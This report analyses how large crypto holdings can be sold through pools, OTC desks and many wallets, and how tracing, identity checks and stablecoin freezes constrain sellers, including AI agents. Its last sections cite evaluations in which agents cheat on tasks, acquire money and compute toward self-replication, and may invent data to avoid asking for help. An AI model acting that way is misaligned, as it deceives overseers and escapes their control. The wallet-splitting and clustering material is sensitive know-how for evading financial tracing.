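where *K* is a constant. If each new buyer is as easy to find as the last, γ is 1 and the discount is the same for a block of any size. If γ is 3, it grows with the square root of the size, like price impact on an order book. If new buyers quickly become almost impossible to find, the exponent approaches 1, so a block twice as large needs almost twice the discount. A holder of an obscure token should expect to be near that end, where a desk has little advantage over a pool.

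### Evidence from block trades

Keim and Madhavan tested their model on 5,625 private trades between 1985 and 1992. The fund manager Dimensional Fund Advisors took the other side of every trade. The companies whose shares were traded were small, with a median market value of $77 million for the 4,688 blocks that sellers initiated.

Those sellers received on average 4.35% less than the previous day's closing price. The price recovered about 2.8 percentage points of this by the end of the next day, and this temporary part can count as the buyer's payment for taking the block. It was 1.5% for the smallest fifth of blocks and 4.6% for the largest fifth. Even the largest block was less than 8% of the company's shares.

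The price had also been falling for weeks. From four weeks before the trade until the day after it, the price fell by 7.4% relative to the market, and by more for larger blocks. Keim and Madhavan think news of the sale leaked while brokers were offering the block around. On that view, the 4.35% understates the cost, and a seller who had decided to sell four weeks before the trade lost about 10% in total.

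Alternatively, people may tend to sell shares that have been falling. But Keim and Madhavan cite a study by Nelling that strongly supported the leakage explanation, using the same trades and records of when each seller first announced the intention to sell. They also warn that all the trades involved one unusual buyer, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

Asking many desks for competing bids should raise the best offer, but every desk that loses the auction learns that a large sale is coming and can sell first, as in predatory trading. Keim and Madhavan do not count this leakage as a cost of searching for buyers, because in their model the buyers work out the size of the order anyway. They contrast this with an earlier model by Burdett and O'Hara, in which a wider search makes a trade more likely but moves the price more.

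Results from the Paris stock exchange are more favourable to private trades. *Does an Electronic Stock Exchange Need an Upstairs Market?* (2002) finds that negotiated block trades cost only 20% of what they would have cost against the visible offers in the order book, or 35% if hidden offers are included. This supports Grossman's idea that brokers find additional buyers, and the data also fit Seppi's idea that brokers vouch for their clients. But the comparison covers only trades that brokers completed, so it cannot show what would have happened to a seller for whom they found no buyer.

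Evidence from crypto is less encouraging. Galati and De Blasis studied about 18,000 large bitcoin trades on Gemini from December 2018 to December 2020, about 8% of which were private blocks. Private sales had a smaller lasting effect on the price (0.053%) than large sales in the order book (0.133%). But the total price impact, which includes the temporary discount, was 0.10% for both. Private purchases cost more than public ones.

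The private trades were about a third larger on average, so equal impact could still mean a small saving. Gemini's system is also an automated auction in which dealers know almost nothing about the customer, so it lacks the trust that is supposed to make private trading cheaper. The trades were also in bitcoin, which costs very little to trade privately or publicly.

### Truth Terminal's Fartcoin sale

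The clearest case of a private sale of an AI system's tokens involves Truth Terminal, a chatbot whose wallet held a large amount of the memecoin Fartcoin. In January 2025, 15 million of these tokens were sold privately, worth over $22 million at the price reported at the time.

Humans, not the chatbot, arranged the sale. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that the chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, and a financial committee discussed in early January how to manage the wallet without disturbing the token's market. They accepted an offer from an anonymous buyer. A newly established foundation was to manage the wallet and provide legal support.

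Fartcoin fell by 17% within a day of the news. Amaral (2025), in *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million*, reports a 13% fall and attributes it to a $25 million sale.

The private sale cannot have caused the price fall in the way a sale to a pool would, because a private transfer leaves the pools' reserves unchanged. Other holders may have sold because they feared that the buyer would resell or that Truth Terminal would sell more. The buyer may also have started reselling. The fall may also have had little to do with the sale, since moves of this size are common for memecoins. The $22 million is a paper value, and judging whether the private sale was a good deal would require knowing the discount.

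### Saxony's bitcoin sale

In January 2024, suspects in a film piracy case handed over about 49,858 bitcoin to the German state of Saxony. The public prosecutor's office in Dresden sold them between 19 June and 12 July for €2.64 billion (Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Dresden, *Notveräußerung von fast 50.000 Bitcoins abgeschlossen*, 2024). German law allows such an emergency sale before a trial ends if the property is at risk of losing about 10% or more of its value. The office said it could not speculate on the price or wait for a better one.

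The office commissioned Bankhaus Scheich, a Frankfurt securities bank, to sell the coins in many small batches. It said these sales generally made up less than 1% of bitcoin trading, and that usually over 90% of them took place over the counter. It concluded that sales on this scale had no direct influence on the price.

Others doubted this. Bergmann (2024) points out in *Opportunity missed* that bitcoin's price fell below €50,000 during the sale and rose above €60,000 soon afterwards, while Saxony received an average of €52,944 per coin. Christopher writes in *German Govt. Shares Report on Its Bitcoin Sales* that the sales "certainly didn't feel like" they had no direct influence. Rowe (2024) reported on 10 July in *Germany's sale of 0.25% of the world's Bitcoin adds to crypto market* that bitcoin had fallen about 19% since 6 June.

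Selling 1% of daily volume on each of 24 days adds up to 24% of one day's volume. With a daily volatility of 3%, the square-root law gives a rough estimate of peak impact of about 1.5%. Crypto exchanges have often exaggerated their trading volumes, but even if the true volume was only a tenth of the reported figure, the estimate is less than 5%. The sales alone therefore probably did not cause most of the fall, part of which came before they began on 19 June.

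There were other sellers too. Rowe mentions that the failed exchange Mt. Gox had started repaying $9 billion in bitcoin to its creditors, and that the US government was selling seized coins.

Anyone could watch the coins leave the German authorities' known addresses, and news outlets reported how many remained. One executive told Rowe that this announced the sales in advance and let other traders sell first. An OTC desk can conceal who buys and at what price, but it cannot conceal transfers from a publicly known address. Saxony had no bad news about bitcoin and was legally required to sell, so by Seppi's reasoning buyers should have found it easy to trust. Traders could still fear that its sales would lower the price.

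### Galaxy's sale of 80,000 bitcoin

A year later, an even larger sale caused less trouble. On 25 July 2025, Galaxy Digital announced in *Galaxy Executes One of the Largest Notional Bitcoin Transactions Ever* (2025) that it had sold more than 80,000 bitcoin, worth over $9 billion, for an investor from bitcoin's earliest years.

Baird reports in *Bitcoin shrugs off $9bn Galaxy dump with 'barely a blip'* that Bitcoin's price dipped from around $118,000 to $115,000 and had recovered by Sunday, two days after the announcement. On 80,000 coins, a $3,000 drop comes to $240 million, or about 2.5% of their value.

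Some observers still thought the sale was clumsy. Baird quotes Eric Balchunas, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, who asked why anyone would sell $9 billion "in one shot" and guessed that the slippage was enormous. Adam Back, who runs the bitcoin company Blockstream, asked why the seller had used neither an OTC desk nor a TWAP order. Baird writes that the coins went to exchanges, but that does not show how they were sold, because a desk can hold coins at an exchange and deliver them to private buyers there.

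In Galaxy Digital's *Second Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Michael Novogratz attributed the mild reaction to some mix of luck and timing. Companies that raise money from shareholders to hold bitcoin happened to be buying heavily at the time, so the sale met unusually strong demand. An obscure token rarely has buyers like these, and a desk cannot create them.

Neither document gives the average sale price, Galaxy's fee or the buyers' names. They also leave out where the trades happened, how long the selling took, and whether Galaxy bought any of the coins for its own account or hedged against a falling price. Without the average price, outsiders cannot calculate the slippage. The dip in the public price is a poor substitute, because a private buyer may have paid less than the public price, and selling may have begun before the period that Baird describes.

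When an analyst asked how Galaxy had won the client, Novogratz replied that the company was "really religious about not speaking about why clients do things". Yet Galaxy had already announced that the sale was part of the client's estate planning. The client may simply have been happy to share this. But Seppi's theory would also predict that a seller would give this kind of reason, because it suggests that the client knew nothing bad about bitcoin.

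### Identity checks at desks and exchanges

Galaxy, Bankhaus Scheich and Truth Terminal's foundation could all deal with a known person or institution on the seller's side. The underlying legal duties are much the same for desks and centralized exchanges but vary by country.

In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act generally treats a business that exchanges crypto for customers as a money transmitter. It must register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, and most states also require a licence. It must verify its customers' identities, keep records, run an anti-money-laundering programme and report suspicious transactions. When it sends larger amounts to another financial firm, it must include details of the sender and recipient. Sanctions law separately forbids dealing with people or addresses on the government's lists.

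A desk will normally ask where a client's tokens came from, because it cannot judge whether a $500,000 sale is suspicious without some idea of their source. US rules do not require the same source-of-funds questions for every client. Banks and securities brokers that trade crypto have further duties, such as identifying the people who own or control a corporate client.

In the European Union, a desk or exchange needs authorisation under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation. Firms already operating could continue under national rules until 1 July 2026 at the latest. Authorised firms must identify each client and the people who ultimately own or control it, establish the purpose of the relationship and monitor transactions, checking the source of funds where necessary. Since the end of 2024, such firms have had to include information on the sender and recipient with every crypto transfer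 they make to one another, however small. In July 2027, a single EU regulation is due to replace most national rules against money laundering.

Under all these rules, the client is a person or an organisation. An AI system has no legal standing, so a person or an organisation has to open the account and explain where the tokens came from. Someone who bought them on an exchange can usually show purchase records. It is harder to explain 5% of a memecoin's supply that strangers sent to a trading bot, even if nobody did anything wrong.

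#### What a desk can do with a doubtful client

A desk can refuse the trade without proof of a crime, and in the EU it generally must refuse if it cannot complete its checks. The client keeps the tokens but has lost time, and the desk now knows that someone wants to sell them.

A desk can lower its bid if it suspects that the client has more tokens to sell, or if it expects other firms to hesitate to buy tokens with a complicated history. A lower price can offset these commercial risks but does not solve a legal problem, because a desk that knowingly buys stolen tokens may be committing a crime itself.

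The desk can also delay the trade while it asks for documents or traces the tokens. In the EU, a firm that suspects money laundering generally has to hold off on the transaction until it has reported its suspicion, and the authorities can then suspend the transaction for longer. Delay is risky for a seller of a volatile token. At 20% daily volatility, 500,000 tokens priced at $1 each typically gain or lose about $100,000 in value in a day.

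The desk can report the client, and often has to. US and EU law forbid it from telling the client it has done so. A seller under investigation may therefore notice only a slow reply, or may complete the trade and have the proceeds frozen later.

#### Unlicensed brokers

Some people trade crypto privately without the required registration or checks, and official findings suggest that dealing with them is expensive and risky. In 2020, the US Justice Department reported that an unlicensed exchanger in California had charged commissions of up to 25%, well above the market rate. He later received a two-year prison sentence. If a broker in the running example sold the tokens patiently for $445,000 and kept 25%, the seller would get $333,750, almost exactly what the pool pays immediately.

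Customers can also lose everything they send to a dishonest broker. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, sued the head of a supposed escrow company whose customers sent about $7 million for bitcoin they never received. He had falsely assured them that the bitcoin was secure. A seller who sends tokens to a dishonest broker faces the same risk, and is in a weak position to complain after choosing the broker to avoid identity checks.

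Authorities also pursue people who convert stolen tokens. In 2023, the US Treasury sanctioned two OTC traders in China and Hong Kong for helping to turn cryptocurrency stolen by North Korean hackers into ordinary money. Once a trader is sanctioned, regulated firms that follow US rules must block the trader's property, and they may examine anyone whose funds came from the trader's addresses.

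## Passing the holding through many wallets

Spreading the tokens over many wallets and selling from each can only hide who is selling or where the tokens came from. It doesn't bring in new buyers, another pool or a dealer willing to hold the tokens.

### Ten wallets and one pool

A pool's formula depends on the reserves and the size of the trade, not on the seller's address. In the running example, ten wallets that each sell 50,000 tokens into the pool, one right after another, raise the same $333,333 as one wallet selling all 500,000.

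After Uniswap v2's 0.3% fee, the ten wallets would receive a total of $332,538, slightly less than the $332,666 that one wallet would receive. The fee stays in the pool's reserves, so the tokens that the first wallets pay in fees lower the price for the later ones. Using ten wallets also takes up to twenty transactions, half of them to fill the wallets, and each transaction has a network fee.

Moving tokens from one wallet to another leaves the pools unchanged and costs only the network fee. Swapping them for a different token on the way costs more, because the holder also pays a pool fee on every swap. After *n* swaps with a 0.3% fee, the holder has 0.997^*n* of the original value left. Five swaps cost 1.49%, or $4,970 on $333,333, and twenty cost 5.8%.

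That excludes price impact, which can easily exceed the fees. If each of the five swaps goes through a different pool with $10 million on each side, the $333,333 shrinks to about $281,800, a loss of 15.5%.

Hiding could still improve the seller's price indirectly, by keeping predatory traders from noticing the sale. The seller would then keep the money they would have made, which was $49,242 in the earlier example. But the transfers into the wallets are on the same public ledger as the sales, and anyone watching the token's largest address will see them. Liquidity providers can also withdraw when the price starts to fall, without knowing who is selling. Barone and Lillo found that hidden orders on Hyperliquid typically moved the price more than announced ones, so anonymity does not reliably earn a better price.

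### How analysts group wallets

An address has no name attached, but the ledger permanently records every transfer. Analysts use this record to follow tokens from address to address (tracing) and to group addresses that probably have the same owner (clustering). Putting a name to an address or a group is called attribution.

The best-known clustering rule comes from Bitcoin. A transaction can spend coins from several addresses, but it must be signed with the key to each one, so the same owner probably controls them all. If one transaction connects addresses A and B, and another connects B and C, the rule puts all three in one group. A transaction made years later can join two groups that had seemed unrelated.

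*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (Harrigan and Fretter, 2016) explains why such a simple rule works so well. People reuse addresses, and they often combine addresses when they could have avoided it. Groups also grow step by step, and a few very large ones are at the centre of the flow of money. Once an investigator can name the owner of one address in a group, perhaps from an exchange's customer records, the name applies to the rest.

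The rule does not work on Ethereum because an ordinary transaction there has only one sender. Analysts there depend more on transfers between wallets and on similarities in how the wallets behave. Accuracy figures for Bitcoin are therefore only a rough guide for a seller whose tokens trade in Ethereum pools. But an obscure token has few holders and few places to trade, so its largest seller has fewer other traders to hide among.

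### How accurate the grouping is

To measure accuracy, researchers need to know who owns the addresses, and they seldom do. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) mentions one of the few data sets, covering 37,585 wallets, which a researcher could obtain only because of a flaw in a wallet program. The paper describes the shared-signature rule as the safest and most effective one in use. But some transactions combine coins from unrelated people, and the rule then assigns every address linked to any of them to a single owner. The paper warns that such mistakes can lead to false convictions.

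*Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) tested a different set of rules. A Bitcoin payment usually returns the remainder to the payer as change, often at a new address, and these rules are used to guess which receiving address is the payer's. On transactions where the change address was known, individual rules had true positive rates from 2.1% to 46.7% and false positive rates from 0.1% to 12.9%. The rule that found the most change addresses had a false positive rate of only 1.2%.

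Small error rates still matter, because one false link merges two whole groups. *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025) applied two rules to Cardano, another public blockchain. Separately, the rules produced about 19.2 million and 18.5 million groups, but together they produced only 8.8 million. Combining rules finds more true links, but it also lets each rule's errors merge groups formed by the other. According to the study, false links may have created its "superclusters", but it did not measure how many false links there were.

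Police and companies mostly buy this information from specialised firms. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) tested the market leader, Chainalysis, against data from three illicit services that authorities had seized. Its attribution was between 24.54% and 94.85% accurate, with less than 0.5% false positives. The paper calls this a reliable lower bound, meaning that an address Chainalysis attributes to a service almost certainly belongs to it, but the firm may miss many of the service's other addresses.

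Three services are a small sample, and Lubbertsen and colleagues struggled to generalise their results when they included a second provider. They also found that coverage changes over time, which is a problem for anyone relying on many wallets because the sales stay on the ledger and an analyst can connect them long afterwards.

Tracing can miss links between wallets, which helps a seller who is hiding, and it can also draw false links that harm people who have nothing to do with the sale. An exchange can refuse a deposit because of a probable link, long before there is enough evidence for a court. The owner of a wrongly grouped wallet may not learn of the mistake until a deposit is refused.

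Passing tokens through many wallets can also hurt a seller whose tokens are legitimate. A regulated desk or exchange may ask where the tokens came from, and a direct purchase is easier to document than a path through twenty wallets.

### The Bybit theft

In *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI estimated that the February 2025 theft from the centralized exchange Bybit took approximately $1.5 billion, far more than most sellers will ever have. It said the thieves had converted some of the tokens to bitcoin and other assets and dispersed them across thousands of addresses on several blockchains. The FBI listed 51 Ethereum addresses and urged exchanges, analytics firms and other companies to block transactions connected with the laundering.

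According to ForkLog, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, wrote on 4 March that the thieves had converted 83% of the stolen ether into bitcoin, using 6,954 wallets with an average of 1.71 bitcoin each. He still counted 77% of the stolen money as traceable. ForkLog also reported his figures for 20 March, in *Ben Zhou*, and later those for 21 April.

| Date in 2025 | Traceable | Lost from view | Frozen |
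|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 March | 88.87% | 7.59% | 3.54% |
| 21 April | 68.57% | 27.59% | 3.84% |

The untraceable share of the stolen money first fell and then more than tripled. It may have fallen because investigators found some trails again in March, or because Bybit changed how it counted. Zhou valued the theft at $1.4 billion, so the later increase was about $280 million. He said the untraceable money had gone mainly through specialised laundering services, so its disappearance is not good evidence that spreading tokens over many wallets works by itself.

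Only about $54 million had been frozen after two months, so by this measure tracing achieved little. Bybit could see where some $960 million was but could not stop it from moving, because the thieves had taken ether and converted most of it into bitcoin, and neither currency has an issuer who can block a wallet.

But the thieves could not spend most of this money without finding someone to accept it. The FBI expected them to convert it to ordinary currency eventually. Zhou called the weeks after 4 March critical for freezing funds, because the coins would begin to reach exchanges, OTC desks and person-to-person markets. A counterparty there could recognise the coins and refuse them.

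The published shares do not show how much this hindered the thieves. Money that could no longer be traced may have been sold, or it may still be in unidentified wallets. Traceable money may also have been sold to buyers who did not check its history or did not care.

### How stablecoin issuers freeze tokens

A stablecoin's issuer can freeze tokens, which nobody could do with Bybit's ether. The program behind the token includes a list of blocked addresses, and the issuer can add to it. The program rejects any transfer of tokens from a blocked address. The tokens still appear in the wallet, but the owner cannot sell or spend them.

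A stablecoin issuer can block an address without the owner's key or name. If the owner divides the coins among ten wallets, the issuer has to block ten addresses instead of one, which is easy once someone has linked them. A seller who exchanges a volatile token for a stablecoin therefore avoids most of the price risk but gives a company the power to freeze the money.

Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, says it freezes tokens at the request of law enforcement and follows the US sanctions list. In April 2026, it announced that it had frozen $344 million at two addresses after US authorities shared information about them (Tether, 2026). It said it had frozen more than $4.4 billion in total, including over $2.1 billion connected to US authorities, and had supported more than 2,300 cases.

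The total had passed $7 billion by the end of October, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*. Tether had helped the US Justice Department, the Secret Service and the FBI freeze more than 3,590 wallets holding about $1.6 billion. The analytics firm Elliptic counted about 5,700 blocked wallets across all issuers by the end of 2025, ForkLog reported.

Tether's totals are its own claims, which it published while defending itself against criticism over Iranian funds. Official statements confirm some individual cases. In *U.S. Attorney's Office EDNC Announces Seizure of $61 Million*, for example, federal prosecutors in North Carolina describe how investigators traced money from investment scams to a set of addresses and seized over $61 million in USDT.

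#### What happens after a freeze

Tether's freezes usually last. COINTURK's *Tether, dondurulan USDT'lerin 1,28 milyar dolarını yeniden ihraç etti* reports figures from the analytics firm BitOK for May 2024 to May 2026. On Ethereum, Tether froze $481.6 million in the first year and later released 19% of it. It froze $403.2 million in the second year and released 1.2%, though that share may still rise because those freezes are more recent. On Tron, another blockchain where USDT is common, 94% of the tokens frozen before May 2024 were still locked two years later.

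Victims can still recover funds when the release rate is low, because Tether can destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to the rightful owner. It says it has reissued $1.28 billion to victims and law enforcement. But owners first have to prove their claim, which can take months or years if several countries are involved. COINTURK cites a Bloomberg report that Tether's lawyers had discussed fees of up to 20% in some cases. Tether says the fees help cover its legal costs.

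These delays and fees also affect people whose wallets Tether has blocked by mistake. Others lose money by sending it to a wallet that is already blocked. BitOK found 463 wallets that received another $65.7 million after they were blocked, and that money was later destroyed.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest crypto exchange. It was probably the biggest crypto theft in history. Two days later, the FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it had named in the Bybit case, and listed 628 addresses for companies to block, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). North Korea has denied involvement.

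This time the thieves had taken large amounts of stablecoins, and the issuers reacted within the hour. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), citing the analytics firm TRM Labs, reports that Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main theft and that Circle, the issuer of USDC, froze $823 million three minutes later. Tether claims it froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes. The two accounts may measure from different starting points or count different wallets, but in both, Tether acted before the thieves had exchanged most of their USDT.

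According to UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack*, Elliptic traced about 90,000 transactions over the following weeks through more than 27,000 wallets on at least 16 blockchains. It found that companies and authorities had frozen or seized $2.85 billion, about 45% of the stolen money. For Bybit, the share was less than 4% after two months.

The number of wallets does not explain this difference, since the Binance thieves also used thousands. The main reason is the kind of token they stole. TRM Labs counted more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, that no issuer could freeze.

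The thieves therefore kept control of a vast sum, but they seem to have spent little of it by late November. Elliptic estimated that about $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the theft on 20 November, and found little evidence that anyone had converted the stolen crypto into cash. The money in those wallets and the frozen money together account for about $5.2 billion. The other $1.1 billion or so is harder to account for, partly because prices change and professional launderers may have taken over some of the tokens. At least $247 million had gone into transactions that make money harder to follow.

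Three weeks is also a short time, so a low figure for Binance in November may not last. After the Bybit theft, the share of funds that could no longer be traced rose by 20 percentage points in the month after 20 March. Most sellers would attract far less attention than either group of thieves. Nobody is likely to list the addresses behind a $500,000 holding unless someone reports it stolen, though regulated desks and exchanges would still check the seller's identity.

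#### Seizures and court orders

Frozen tokens do not go back to their owner automatically. Hindustan Times' *FBI seizes $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department had court permission by 12 November to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen money. The government then typically files a claim, and a judge decides who owns the assets.

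On 18 November, Binance also obtained a worldwide freezing order covering up to $6.5 billion from a court in Abu Dhabi, according to Coin Insider's *Court Allows Blockchain Notices in Binance Recovery Case*. The order cannot stop the thieves from moving bitcoin out of a wallet they control, but exchanges can restrict the accounts of customers who deposit it. Binance's lawyers have identified about 26,000 addresses and update the list as the stolen assets move, so that potential counterparties can check it.

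Some of those addresses may belong to people who had no part in the theft. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, notes that not all the wallets the issuers targeted belonged to the hackers. If only 0.5% of the lawyers' list were wrong, that would be 130 addresses. Someone who unknowingly accepted stolen tokens could also appear on the list, and would have to explain to an exchange or an issuer how they got them.

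## What changes when the seller is an AI system

An AI system that sells tokens deals with the same pools, order books and buyers as a person. It can watch them around the clock, wait as long as it has to and do many things at once. But it cannot sign a contract in its own name, and it has little to show a counterparty who asks for proof of identity.

### Attention, patience and parallel work

Constant attention adds little when the seller follows a fixed schedule, because ordinary software can follow one too. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) describes TWAP as a standard algorithm at banks and hedge funds, and CoW Swap offers it to anyone with a crypto wallet.

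Watching the market also costs money if a language model does it. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six language-model agents on the real internet for about twelve weeks to see whether they could keep themselves going. At first, a timer woke the earliest agent every five minutes. Overnight it woke dozens of times and just went back to sleep, but each wake-up cost a few cents, and together they used up most of its daily budget. A simple program could watch the price more cheaply and call the model only when something unusual happens, but a human seller can also use such a program.

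Waiting between sales helps only if new buyers arrive. If the seller's running costs are $15 a day, selling ten daily slices costs about $150, far less than the $112,000 or so that slicing gained in the running example when the price recovered halfway each time. Waiting makes no sense for a small holding, because selling 1,000 tokens at once loses about $1 to slippage, less than a day's running costs.

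An AI system can also have less time to sell than a person. Someone with a salary can leave tokens unsold for a year, but a system that pays its own bills has to sell before it runs out of money, and a fall in the price could shut it down. In Almgren and Chriss's model, a seller with such a strong aversion to risk should sell faster. A system whose owner pays the bills doesn't face this pressure.

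Working in parallel gives an AI system little advantage when it sells to liquidity pools, because aggregators already search them. If many copies of an agent sell the same token, they use up the same buyers, just as one seller using ten wallets would.

An AI system could gain more by finding buyers who are not already in the market. In Keim and Madhavan's model of block trades, the discount depends on the size of the block and the cost of searching for buyers. If an agent cut that search cost by 90%, the discount would shrink by about 68% when each new buyer is as easy to find as the last (γ = 1), and by about 44% when each is harder to find (γ = 3). It would barely change when there are hardly any further buyers, as is likely for an obscure token. The model also assumes that buyers will deal with whoever contacts them. An agent that contacts thousands of people about its holding would reveal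 to them that it wants to sell.

### Learned execution

A program might beat a fixed schedule if it learns when to trade through reinforcement learning, with a reward for lower trading costs. For a seller who does not mind risk, the program can improve on TWAP only where the market departs from the Almgren–Chriss assumptions. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) mentions one such opportunity, which is that prices tend to recover during pauses in the trading.

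*Reinforcement Learning for Execution under Dynamic Fees in a Closed-Loop DEX Simulator* (Wang, 2026) tested this for decentralized exchanges. The simulated market has two constant-product pools whose fees change with their reserves and with the price elsewhere. Other traders prefer the cheaper pool, and an arbitrageur corrects price differences. The program has fifty one-minute steps to buy an amount equal to 5% of one pool's token reserve. At each step it can wait or buy between 10% and 50% of what it still has to buy.

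The main benchmark is a simple rule that weighs the immediate cost of each possible trade against an estimated cost of waiting. Wang tuned this rule before the final test, which used 1,000 simulated runs not used in development. The gain depended on whether the program traded before or after everyone else in each step.

| Position of the program's trade | Cost under the simple rule | Cost under the learned program | Gain |
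|---|---|---|---|
| Before the others | 100.6 basis points | 85.7 | 14.9 |
| Random | 102.2 basis points | 96.6 | 5.6 |
| After the others | 113.6 basis points | 100.3 | 13.3 |

Wang had chosen the last row in advance as the main result. On a $500,000 order, 13.3 basis points is $665.

The program mostly bought in about sixteen small pieces, waited while the price rose and traded when both prices and fees were low. It did worse than the simple rule when the price dips it waited for never came. A more basic learner stopped trading altogether, because every trade had an immediate cost and waiting had almost none.

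Nearly all of the gain came from the changing fees. When Wang trained and tested the program with constant fees, it did 0.4 basis points worse than the simple rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Uniswap v2's fee is constant, so the study gives no reason to expect a gain there. A program trained to trade first also lost most of its advantage when it had to trade after the others. Wang does not present the result as evidence that anyone could earn this profit in a real market.

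*RL-Exec* (2025) reports that its program beat TWAP at selling bitcoin on an order book, in tests using recorded prices from February 2020. The average gain was 2.25 basis points over half an hour, 7.59 over an hour and 22.96 over two hours, or about $113, $380 and $1,148 on a $500,000 sale. The program's results varied more from day to day than TWAP's.

Recorded prices are a weak test of a program selling a large order, because the recorded traders cannot react to its trades. Wang gave up on historical data for this reason and built a simulator. *RL-Exec* includes an estimate of temporary price impact in its costs, which partly addresses this problem but does not show how other traders would have behaved.

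The largest of these gains is less than 0.25%, while the single sale in the running example has slippage of 33.3%. A person who owns the tokens can also run either program.

### Legal standing, history and recourse

Legal systems do not treat AI software as an independent legal actor, according to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026). Liability usually falls on the people who develop, deploy or operate it. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to go ahead against a chatbot's developers.

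Responsibility is less clear when an agent does something nobody asked for. *AI Identity* (2026) states that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its authority. An OTC desk that bought stolen tokens from such an agent would not know whom to sue, so it has one more reason to insist that its client be a person or company.

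An AI system can sell to a pool without legal standing. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2026) explains that anyone with a pair of cryptographic keys can have a blockchain address. Programs on the blockchain can exchange assets without either side having to trust the other. When someone sells to a pool, the tokens and the payment move in the same transaction or not at all, so the seller does not need a court to enforce the deal. Legal standing matters once the seller wants dollars, a private sale or a remedy for a mistake. The trader who lost $50 million in March 2026 could at least ask for the fee back after proving their identity.

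#### The human partner

An agent that needs a signature has to find a person or company to provide it. That partner can keep the money, and the agent cannot sue.

This risk can cancel out the benefit of a private sale. In the running example, at 4% daily volatility, the agent does better with a single sale to the pool if the partner takes more than 22% of the desk's highest bid of $428,000. The same is true on average if there is more than a 22% chance that the partner will keep everything. An agent that can sell in slices for $445,000 by itself would not get a better price from the desk, and would need the partner only to turn the proceeds into dollars.

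The partner also takes a risk, because it must explain to the desk where the tokens came from and may be legally responsible if the explanation is false. An honest partner would want evidence, and the agent's word may not be enough. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

#### Reputation and punishment

People often keep their promises because they have something to lose. Pearson argues in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* that money can restrain an AI agent in this way only if the agent has a lasting identity, values money highly and is subject to a legal system that can credibly threaten it. An agent that can abandon its address and continue under a new one lacks a lasting identity, so a desk has little reason to trust its reputation.

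The agents in *OpenLife* built a system to distinguish autonomous agents from people pasting in a model's answers. In it, established agents sign a digital fingerprint of one another's memory. These signatures may convince another agent that it is dealing with the same system as last week, but a desk could not use them to learn where the tokens came from or who would be accountable for them.

The lack of legal standing also removes a restraint, because the fines and prison terms that deter human sellers don't apply to software. Marino and Juels worry that if an agent runs on a decentralized network and uses cryptocurrency to do harm, there may be nobody to prosecute and no way to confiscate its funds. They want developers to test agents' ability to use blockchains before release, and fraud-detection systems to look for harmful behaviour by agents.

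The claim that blockchain accounts can never be frozen is too broad. It holds for bitcoin and ether, but not for stablecoins or tokens like WLFI. An AI system that holds these tokens can have them frozen like any other holder, and has a harder time getting the freeze reversed.

Qu and colleagues discuss giving agents a limited legal personality, like that of a company. A court could then fine an agent or order it to stop, and the law could require it to carry insurance or deposit a bond. A desk would also have a client it could identify. But the people behind a harmful agent could use its legal personality to escape blame. *Self-Sovereign Agent* therefore favours rules that let authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds and that keep the people who deploy or profit from it liable.

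### Tests with money and identity checks

The UK government's AI Security Institute created RepliBench in 2025 to measure skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet without help. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The five best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on new computers and to keep their access.

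These percentages combine several kinds of task, so 60% is not the success rate for identity checks. The tasks are also simplified, and AISI considered models unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete many steps in a row undetected. If five independent steps each had a 60% chance of success, all five would succeed about 8% of the time. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try.

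The models in these tests are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better. But a better model won't necessarily get past a rule that requires a human. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that had to publish an app in Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes it wrote a simple breathing-exercise app and a privacy policy, filled in the forms and submitted everything for review. Apple accepted the app ten days later.

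People had to step in five times. Only one was due to a weakness of the agent, which could not find login details that the researchers had provided. The other four came from Apple's restrictions on automated logins, a required human approval before the release, and a software crash. The developer account already existed, so the agent did not have to prove anyone's identity to get one.

According to the paper, the researchers' framing of the task may have encouraged the agent to avoid asking for help, even if it had to invent data. Invented data might get an app rejected in review, but on a desk's form about the source of a client's funds, it could make the person who signed the form liable for fraud.

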